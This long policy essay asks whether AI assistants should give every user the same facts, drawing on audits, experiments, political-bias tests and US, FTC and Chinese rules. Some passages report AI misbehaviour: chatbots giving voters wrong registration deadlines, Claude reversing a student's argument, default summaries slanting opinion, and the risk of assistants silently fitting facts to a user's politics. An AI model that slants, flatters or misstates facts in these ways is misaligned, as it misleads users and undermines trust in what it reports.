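Svensson, also an economist, thinks that readers drew the wrong lesson from the model. In a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) works out when more accurate public information does harm. It can do so only if people care more about matching others than about the truth (r above 0.5) and α is below β(2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than an eighth of β. In the bicycle example this limit is 2, and the loss is greatest when α equals 2.

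For a public estimate to be better than none, α must exceed a higher threshold, β(2r − 1), which is 8 in the example. This threshold is always lower than β, so in this model a public source always helps if it is at least as accurate as each person's private information. Svensson adds that some public information always exists, so it is unrealistic to compare a source with having no public information at all. He had central banks in mind, which spend far more on economic data than any private firm does.

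In a reply, again titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions but name two situations that still worry them. The first is when r is close to 1, which puts the bar almost as high as β. With r = 0.95, for example, a public source needs 90% of the precision of private information. The second is when private opinions share a flaw with the public source because they all reflect the same conventional wisdom. A central bank that has shaped what markets believe may look to markets for evidence and see "merely its own reflection".

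Something similar could happen if an assistant learns from articles that people wrote with its help, since it would treat its own earlier answers as new evidence. Svensson's main point probably still holds for most national statistics, where few people have better private information than a good assistant. It is less convincing for local or recent events, since a shopkeeper on Ann's street may have better information about this month's bicycle prices than any model.

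### A wrong deadline for every voter

The accuracy of assistants is therefore important, and an audit from October 2026 found worrying error rates on voting rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that the firm Dewey Square Group put real voter questions to seven chatbots and AI search products for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. On the practicalities of voting, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

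About three-quarters of the clear errors came from Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. Roughly a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one answer that NPR saw, Claude gave voters in Michigan's 4th congressional district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of the study through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The concern is reasonable, but IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers in a separate internal study and found them comparable. A published comparison would settle the matter better than either statement. The audit also counted answers rather than voters, so it can't show how many people missed a deadline.

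It also doesn't show whether an assistant repeats the same mistake to everyone. Suppose 10,000 people in each of 100 districts ask an assistant how to register to vote, and 5.9% of its answers are misleading. If its mistakes fall at random, about 590 people in every district get a misleading answer. If everyone in a district gets the same answer, all 10,000 people are misinformed in about six districts and no one is misinformed in the rest. The total is the same, but errors concentrated in a few districts are more likely to change the result of a close race.

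An error is also easier to fix when everyone gets the same answer. A county clerk can find it by asking once, and the company can correct it for everybody. The clerk would have to see hundreds of private conversations to find 590 scattered mistakes. The jury theorem leaves out this advantage, which depends on someone checking the answer before the deadline passes.

A shared answer also gives manipulators a better target. NPR reports that campaigns already write material for chatbots to pick up and repeat. If an assistant tells everyone the same thing about a candidate, a campaign that gets a false claim into that answer reaches every user who asks.

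### Would a second assistant catch the mistake?

In the IFPG audit, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so a voter who asks two chatbots has some protection. If one is wrong a third of the time, the other is wrong a tenth of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only about 3% of the time. But both may rely on the same outdated web page, which would make the real figure higher.

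Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examine what users can learn from such comparisons. When three assistants, each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all give the same answer, that answer is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same errors. The user sees three matching answers in either case. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often treated related signals as if they were independent, so users may well trust matching answers too much.

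Disagreement is normal even among good advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. If assistants from different companies disagreed much less often than their error rates would imply, and the questions were not just easy, that would be a sign that they share mistakes. If the companies agreed to give identical answers, that warning sign would be lost.

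### Truths that nobody has to defend

Giving everyone the same answer may leave them with a poor understanding of it, even if it is correct. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, partly true or false. If it is false, people lose the chance to learn why it is wrong. A truth that nobody challenges becomes what he called a "dead dogma". People can repeat it but can't answer a simple objection, and they may eventually forget what it means.

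Suppose everyone in Ann's town has read that a tariff raised bicycle prices by 5%, and nobody has disputed it. A visitor then claims that prices rose only because steel became more expensive. Ann has never had to think about how economists separate the effect of a tariff from that of steel costs. She may give up a true belief, or keep it without knowing whether the visitor has a point.

Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side. His point also matters little for a fact like a registration deadline. It matters most for claims about causes and policies, where knowing the objections helps people understand the conclusion better.

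Mill didn't want people to dispute settled truths forever. He expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as knowledge improved, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates did with his questions. A common answer could do this by including the strongest objections and the replies to them. But Mill also thought people should hear objections from those who sincerely believe them, and an assistant can't offer that sincerity.

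### Essays that end up in the middle

Widespread use of similar assistants may also reduce the variety of opinions that people express. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. Extensive use of the model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side.

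However, the study randomized only access to the model. The 27 or so heavy users chose to let it write much of their text, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to do so. A neutral essay on money and happiness may also be more accurate than one that takes a side.

A second test avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students made small revisions in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks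 did not outweigh the benefits, reversing the student's reason.

The researchers found signs of the same problem in scientific peer review. Language models had written or heavily edited about 21% of the reviews for a major 2026 machine-learning conference. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. Conferences assign each paper several reviewers partly because one may catch what another misses. If several of them rely on similar models, the paper gets fewer independent judgments than the number of reviews suggests.

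These effects came from the normal behavior of ordinary assistants and didn't require a uniform answer policy. A company could give everyone the same facts about self-driving accidents and still help each student argue a different case. But the experiments suggest that people who let a model write for them may adopt the judgements in its text along with the facts.

### One meaning for a contested word

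Some questions have no single correct answer because people disagree about what a word in them means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a model picks one legitimate meaning and answers as though there were no others. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". Instead of reviewing each book, staff asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue, so the screening relied on ChatGPT's interpretation of the phrase.

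Human institutions also settle the meanings of words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that a court has to give reasons, its judges are named, and the losing side can often appeal. A model, by contrast, applies its interpretation to huge numbers of people, many of whom treat a confident reply as final. That interpretation comes partly from the habits that dominate the training data. For example, Gârbacea notes that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one.

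Suppose Ann and Ben ask whether bicycles are still affordable after the tariff. A $420 bicycle may be affordable if the word means that a typical household can buy one from a month's spare income, but it may not be if the word means that the poorest fifth of households can do so. An assistant that uses the first meaning and tells everyone "yes" without saying which meaning it used has made a political choice, even if all its numbers are correct.

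Leaving a phrase's meaning open can also help people cooperate. A coalition may campaign for "fair trade" even though some members mainly want to protect factory jobs and others mainly want to protect poor customers. If every assistant defined the phrase as job protection, some supporters might leave before the two groups could work out a compromise.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often this happens. They accept that a model must often choose one meaning to be useful. They also warn that people misunderstand each other when they get different definitions, so tailoring the meaning to each user would not solve the problem. For the bicycle question, an assistant could give Ann and Ben the same two definitions and the result under each, and leave them to argue about which should guide the policy.

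## Is a uniform answer policy a public good or an imposed orthodoxy?

A uniform answer policy can be both a public good and an imposed orthodoxy. A shared factual baseline benefits everyone, including people who do nothing to maintain it, so users who choose their own answers may do too little to maintain it. But somebody has to decide what the common answer is, and that decision can favour one side. The charge of orthodoxy is much more serious when a government decides for every company than when one company decides for its own product.

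### A choice among 1,001 users

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and there is no practical way to exclude anyone. Clean air is a standard example. An assistant's answers don't qualify, because a company can charge for them. The common ground that forms when many people learn the same facts is a better candidate. Someone who has never used an assistant still benefits from having neighbours who know about the local flood risk.

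Suppose 1,001 people use an assistant that lets each of them choose between accurate answers and agreeable ones, which lean toward what the user already thinks. People tend to enjoy agreement, so choosing agreeable answers adds 1 point to a user's own score. It also makes that user a little harder to argue or plan with, which lowers the score of each of the other 1,000 users by 0.002 points. When k other users choose agreeable answers, Ann's score is 1 − 0.002k if she also chooses them and −0.002k if she chooses accurate ones.

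| Other users who choose agreeable answers | Ann's score with accurate answers | Ann's score with agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 500 | −1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −2 | −1 |

Whatever the others do, Ann is 1 point better off with agreeable answers, and the same is true of everyone else. But her choice lowers the others' combined score by 2 points. If all 1,001 people choose agreeable answers, each ends up at −1, compared with 0 if they had all chosen accurate ones. A rule that gave everyone accurate answers would therefore leave them all better off.

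That conclusion depends on the assumed harm to other users. If each person's choice took less than 0.001 points from every other user, the dilemma would disappear. At 0.0005 points, for example, universal agreement would leave everyone 0.5 points better off than the uniform policy would.

Nobody has measured how much harm personalized answers do by eroding common ground. The slight shifts in the Princeton audit suggest that ChatGPT's current use of memory does little, since answers that barely differ can't erode much of it. A product designed to please could do far more harm. The harm may also not rise steadily as disagreement grows. A town can probably evacuate if 5% of its residents disbelieve a flood warning, but perhaps not if 40% do.

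The example also assumes that the common answer is fair to everyone. Suppose instead that it is slanted against the politics of 300 users, and each loses 1.5 points as a result. The total loss is 450 points, compared with 1,001 under universal agreement, so the policy is still better for the group overall. But it is an imposition on those 300 users, who would each prefer universal agreement because they would lose only 1 point under it.

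### Slant in the default answer

An assistant's ordinary answers can move people's opinions in one direction without stating anything false. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Everyone read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a 1968 student protest movement that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for a liberal framing, a conservative framing or no particular framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

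Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default GPT-4o summaries and 3.67 after the deliberately liberal ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the liberal ones did. The conservative summaries lowered the average to 3.36, mainly by moving people who were already conservative.

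The default shift is small, at 0.14 standard deviations, but a uniform answer would push everyone the same way. If opinions follow a bell curve and the public is evenly split on a policy, a shift of that size would leave about 56% of people on one side. This assumes that everyone reads the summary and that the effect lasts, but the researchers asked for opinions immediately after each summary. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots to look up facts.

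The result is also less certain than the overall average suggests. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default summaries on any group. They found that GPT-4o also framed many similar events in a liberal way, but they tested readers' reactions to only two. The comparison shows only that GPT-4o's summaries had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, not which were fairer.

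A slant like this moves Ann and Ben in the same direction, so it doesn't push them further apart. A company could therefore pass every test of consistency across users and still influence an election.

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results.

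| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers. It was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory, namely that expansion could strengthen the economy. Arya leaned left even though its maker, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on conservative principles.

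Many of these questions concerned policy, such as whether to tax the wealthy more, so the results are evidence of slant in opinions and emphasis, not of false claims. The Decoder also warns that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. On such topics, an accurate model would look biased if the test expected it to support both sides equally. Popular opinion is not a good standard either. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, but disagreeing with the majority on this is not a factual error. Similarly, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American. This is a reason not to let ChatGPT speak for Americans, but it is little evidence of whether its facts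 are right.

Another test partly contradicts the Post's. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Gemini's biased answers leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right, whereas in the Post's test Gemini was balanced and Grok leaned left. The tests used different questions and scoring, so both could be right, but passing one of them doesn't prove that a company's baseline is neutral.

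Forum AI also found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, and in nearly 52% of Grok's. The audit of voters' questions by Innovating for the Public Good found clear errors in only 5.1% of answers, so the estimates depend heavily on what researchers ask and what they count as an error. Even the lower error rate is high if everyone would receive the same answers.

### What companies choose and what the US government buys

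Companies now set the defaults. US Vice President JD Vance attacked this arrangement in a speech after the November 2026 midterms, quoted in The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*. He said that nearly all the creators of powerful models are very progressive and will "embed their worldview" into every answer unless they become accountable to the public. The magazine replies that there is no evidence of companies secretly doing this, and that the one owner caught changing his chatbot to match his politics is Elon Musk, whom Vance named as a possible exception.

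The tests support Vance's claim that many models lean left, but they don't show that anyone intended it. The clearest sign of deliberate steering in the Post's results is Grok's answer on transgender rights, which took only the right-leaning side and matched Musk's public position. Users receive the slant whether or not it was intended, but intent affects the remedy. A company can easily remove an instruction to favour one side, but it may struggle to remove a slant that comes from the text a model learned from. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that Ceren Budak, a researcher at the University of Michigan, wants companies to make their value systems clear.

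The US government has mainly tried to influence answers as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The implementing guidance, issued that December by the White House budget office, is Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It states two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy:

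- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The exception in the neutrality principle allows some personalization. If Ann asks for a Catholic reading of the tariff, she has prompted the judgement herself. Neither principle requires a model to give every user identical answers, but a hidden adjustment to fit Ann's politics would be hard to reconcile with both.

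The guidance tells agencies to put these principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. It explicitly does not cover AI use outside government, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A company that ignores the guidance may lose government contracts, but the guidance does not restrict what the company tells the public.

Compliance is hard to check. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as model descriptions and usage policies, and may ask for the results of the vendors' own bias tests. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. "Ideological" is also hard to define. The order's example of a dogma is DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), a cause associated with the president's opponents. The budget office omitted that example when it restated the principle.

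Agencies have since taken different approaches. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed to ban contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*. The clause it issued, effective from 19 October 2026, drops that ban. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model significantly more biased or less truthful.

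But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. One of the reactions Will (2026) collected in *‘Hallelujah’* was a worry that this phrase has no clear meaning. A vendor that can't tell what would trigger a suspension may avoid anything the current administration might dislike.

The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory but lets each branch adapt the contract language. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may break the rules.

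Purchasing rules can still affect the public if a company finds it cheaper to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. There is little sign of this so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to Washington's political shift. The Post's later test found that most models still leaned left.

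### What companies may tell the public

A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, goes further because it covers the products that ordinary people use. The FTC published it in July 2026 as a draft policy statement on its power to punish deceptive business practices. According to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their products as giving the best answer they can. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it deliberately steers answers toward some other goal without telling them, though ordinary mistakes don't count as deception.

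The draft's example is a company that trains a model to correct for "historical injustices" in a factual answer. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that training a chatbot to avoid discriminating against particular groups could also break the law. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory outputs, and says that obeying such a law is no defence against a federal deception claim.

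On paper, the FTC's proposed policy is a rule about disclosure. A company could keep its chosen slant if it told users clearly and repeatedly that the product does not aim only for the best answer. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* notes that a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. By the same reasoning, an assistant that secretly fits its facts to a user's politics would be deceptive, although the FTC's examples concern steering that affects all users.

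The FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate before it could show that a company had steered away from it. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) makes this objection in its title. That decision is fairly easy if a company hides a recorded price, but much harder if economists disagree about whether the tariff raised the price. The FTC's statement was only a proposal, open for comment until 31 July 2026, and even a final version would explain how the agency reads existing law without creating new duties.

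China directly regulates the answers that AI services give the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. This scope is almost the reverse of the US purchasing order's. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state or that damages the country's image. They must also work to make answers accurate and reliable, but the measures do not put accuracy above the political duties.

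A technical standard published in 2024 shows how providers test for compliance. They keep one set of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The model therefore has to answer many political questions within the state's limits rather than refuse them all.

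DeepSeek works under these rules, yet its answers to the Post's questions about American politics were close to those of GPT-5.5. State control seems to affect answers most on subjects the state cares about, though some of its influence may cross borders. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders around the world.

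| Who sets the rule | What it covers | What a company may tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its own products | Whatever it chooses, within the law |
| US purchasing order and guidance | Models that federal agencies buy | Unaffected |
| FTC proposal | Products marketed to US consumers | Steered answers only with prominent disclosure |
| China's measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Only answers within the state's political limits |

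A purchasing rule is a poor example of imposed orthodoxy, even if its idea of neutrality is biased, because it leaves people free to hear other answers. China's measures are a clear example because they bind every provider that serves the public, so a Chinese user can't legally get a different answer from a domestic rival. The FTC's proposal would fall between the two, and how close it came to orthodoxy would depend on whether the agency punished hidden steering in every direction or only the kind its leaders disliked.

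### Can a procedure replace an authority?

Some online projects try to produce common answers without letting any one person or institution decide what is true. To see how they deal with a side that rejects well-supported facts, suppose Ann's party starts denying that bicycle prices rose at all, although the statistics office recorded a 5% increase.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy tells editors to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. The policy doesn't require equal space for both parties. The article would state the 5% figure as fact and might report separately that the party disputes it. The party's size wouldn't affect how the article presents the figure unless reliable sources also disputed it.

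Wikipedia gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. This keeps a shared set of facts, but people can dispute which sources are reliable. Editors settle those disputes through public discussion, and anyone can read the debate and see every change to the article. People who distrust the sources may still regard the outcome as an orthodoxy, but they can turn to alternatives such as Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. An AI assistant could copy this rule, but it would lack Wikipedia's openness because users can't inspect or change how a model reaches its answer.

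Community Notes, a feature of X, takes the opposite approach to disagreement. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. In simplified form, the system explains each rating like this:

rating = m + h + v × s

Here m is the average rating across all notes, h is the note's general helpfulness, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. X works out v and s from patterns in past ratings, without asking about anyone's party. It publishes a note if h reaches about 0.4.

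Suppose a note gives the 5% figure. A rating of 1 means helpful, 0 means unhelpful, and the average m is 0.5. Ben's side has viewpoint +1 and Ann's side has −1. If everyone on Ben's side rates the note 1 and everyone on Ann's side rates it 0, then:

- Ben's side: 0.5 + h + s = 1
- Ann's side: 0.5 + h − s = 0

Adding the two equations gives h = 0, so X doesn't show the note. This would be true even if Ben's side supplied 80% of the raters, who would easily win an ordinary vote. If 80% of Ann's side also found the note helpful, the second equation would equal 0.8, h would be 0.4, and the note would just qualify. (The real system also allows for generous and harsh raters and is more cautious when a note has few ratings.)

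A note that passes is useful because readers know that people on both sides accepted it. But if one side firmly rejects a fact, the system doesn't show the note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that for 209 of them, X was not showing the notes to all users. The group chose the posts, so the share may not be typical, but we would expect this result from the formula on divisive topics. If an assistant included only facts that passed this test, a party could remove a fact from the baseline by refusing to accept it. Rawls's exception for uncontroversial science has the same weakness.

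For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries each compare four possible replies to between 5 and 20 prompts. The prompts were chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

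The 80% is a rough measure of public support. Participants never read the Model Spec, and the model that applied it had already been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Participants also had to be able to read English. Much of the disagreement was over the kind of question where a shared factual baseline would be most useful.

If many participants belonged to Ann's party, they might prefer a reply that denied the price rise. OpenAI could ignore that preference, because its staff reviewed every proposed change and rejected some. This review protects the facts from popular mistakes, but it also makes the survey only advisory. OpenAI admits that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy and that no single default will satisfy everyone. It suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with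 different values. It would be harmless for these defaults to differ in tone, but letting them differ on facts would give up the shared baseline.

Wikipedia's approach is therefore the best of the three for recorded facts like the bicycle price, because it doesn't let a party overturn them by vote. Community Notes is better at finding statements that both sides already accept. A survey suits questions about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should volunteer criticism of a conspiracy theory, better than questions about whether the theory is true.

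### Does competition protect users or divide them?

If one company's uniform answers are slanted, its users can go to a rival, and critics can compare the two. This is the main reason a single company's policy is less worrying than a law or agreement that binds all companies. But users have less choice than companies advertise. A conservative might leave ChatGPT for Grok or Arya, yet both still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in the Post's test. Brookings found that new chatbots on conservative social media sites are starting to divide the market, though their performance is uneven.

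Competition can also undo the public good. In the example of the 1,001 users, suppose one company gives everyone accurate answers while a rival offers agreeable ones. Each user gains 1 point by switching to the rival, whatever the others do, so the first company loses its customers and cannot preserve common ground by itself. If supporters of different parties also prefer different models, the users will divide along party lines. The companies could prevent this by agreeing to give the same answers, but then a user who thought those answers were slanted could not switch to a company that gave different ones.

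The outcome is less bleak if users also benefit from being right. Suppose Ben is deciding whether his mother should get a vaccine, and an accurate answer is worth 5 points to him. He will choose the accurate assistant even though he would enjoy agreement. He has less reason to do so for political questions, because one vote almost never decides an election, so he loses almost nothing by voting on a false belief. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". His idea suggests that competition will do more to keep assistants accurate about medicine than about tariffs.

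A government can partly make up for this by paying for accuracy as a customer. That is the best argument for the US purchasing order, which rewards truthful models without forbidding any others. The argument is weaker if the government can drop a model over "ideological content" that it has never defined, because vendors would then have a reason to please the administration rather than to be accurate.

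Competition also corrects only the errors that users can discover. Ann would notice at the shop if an assistant was wrong about the price of a bicycle, but she probably wouldn't notice if it was wrong about why the price had risen.

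## What rules could keep facts common while explanations vary?

Users can rarely tell when someone else got different facts, so they can't enforce a shared factual baseline by switching assistants. A workable rule would fix a short list of claims for each contested question and let assistants explain them differently. OpenAI's published policy already rules out much of the tailoring that a model might base on inference, though it is vaguer about emphasis. An auditor could check whether two users received the same claims but couldn't show that the list is neutral.

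### What OpenAI promises

ChatGPT's settings let people adjust its tone and give it standing instructions. According to OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), these controls "don't change the facts" but help tailor how ChatGPT communicates them.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's rules for its models, assigns every rule and instruction to one of five levels of authority.

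| Level | Where its rules come from | What can override a default at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the models, plus some defaults | An explicit instruction from the developer |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults | An explicit instruction from the user or developer |
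| Guideline | Defaults only | A hint, including one from the user's history |

OpenAI promises that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalization will never override a principle above guideline level. The objectivity rule and the rules against lying and sycophancy are one step higher, at user level. So a model may infer from Ann's old conversations that she likes short answers, but not that she wants one-sided ones. Under the sycophancy rule, the facts in an answer to an objective question also shouldn't depend on how the user phrases it.

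But Ann can override the objectivity rule with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that truthfulness and objectivity should not "quietly drift", and that requiring users to ask explicitly for "a different factual stance" keeps the change visible. This is hard to reconcile with the promise that ChatGPT's controls don't change the facts, because custom instructions are one of those controls. Ann could use them to tell ChatGPT always to treat the tariff as harmless. Read literally, the policy would count this as an explicit request in every later conversation, even after she had forgotten it.

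The promise has other gaps. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to keep the promise but doesn't require them to. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI also makes an exception for legal compliance when it adapts its products to different countries, so a national law could change what people there learn.

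### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has revised the rules several times since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions that assume a political view. OpenAI announced a larger revision on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists no further revisions through 24 November.

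The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on context, memory and personalization. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model must not infer that preference merely from a guess about what the person wants to hear. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the levels of authority are essentially unchanged.

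In one new example, a user mentions being a committed Democrat and, in a later conversation, asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to federal agencies. In the good answer, the model explains the decision and reports what supporters and critics say about it. In the bad one, it opens by saying that the court's conservative majority has made the agencies' job much harder.

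thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. That is a fair criticism here, because the bad answer takes a side in its opening line. OpenAI's heading for the example forbids silently filtering political coverage, so leaving out the critics would clearly break the rule. It is less clear whether the model may report both sides but give the Democrat's side three times as much space. The Princeton researchers suspect that memory changes what ChatGPT emphasizes, so such cases may be the most common ones.

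OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The first Princeton audit began only two days after the revision, so the slight shift it found toward users' own parties is weak evidence of whether the new guidance works.

### What the other companies promise

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wants Claude to serve people across political divides as a judge or civil servant would, by giving balanced information and preferring neutral terms to loaded ones. Claude should still state clear evidence plainly, even if some people don't want to hear it. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's approach of principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Good character may help in situations that no rule covers, but an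 outsider can check a specific rule more easily.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported results from its Paired Prompts test, which used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4 and 89% for GPT-5. A high score means a model helps both political sides equally well when it doesn't use the user's history.

Google says the Gemini app should present several viewpoints on divisive political topics unless the user asks for a particular one. xAI has published many of Grok's standing instructions since May 2025, including one from that summer to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Both policies concern balance within a single answer, so they don't settle whether Ann and Ben should get the same facts.

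### A consistency rule for facts

OpenAI already requires its models to treat users alike when grading work. In an example in the Model Spec, the model scores two identical proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria. Giving Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5 breaks a root-level rule on fairness, which no user or developer can override.

A similar rule for factual answers would apply to one question and any two users. Their answers must match on:

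- the core claims
- the confidence with which the assistant states them
- the strongest evidence against its conclusion

Answers may differ in vocabulary, examples, order and length. An explicit request counts as part of the question, so Ann can still ask for the best case for the tariff, and Ben should get the same case if he asks for it.

Take the question of whether the bicycle tariff raised prices. The typical price rose from $400 to $420 in a year. Suppose prices also rose by 2% in a neighbouring country with no tariff, which suggests that something else, such as the cost of steel, caused part of the increase. The core of every answer would then be that prices rose by 5%, that the tariff probably caused most of the rise, and that prices rose by 2% in the country with no tariff.

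| User | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | "Yes, probably. Bicycles went from $400 to $420, or 5%, and the tariff probably caused most of that. It's $20 on something people buy once in several years. The best reason for doubt is that prices also rose by 2% next door, where there is no tariff." | Passes |
| Ben | "Prices rose by 2% next door without a tariff, so some increase was likely anyway. But here they rose by 5%, from $400 to $420, and the tariff probably caused most of it. If you cycle to work, that's a $20 surcharge on commuting." | Passes |
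| Ann | "Prices went up a little, from $400 to $420. But they were rising next door too, where there is no tariff, so it's hard to say how much the tariff had to do with it." | Fails |

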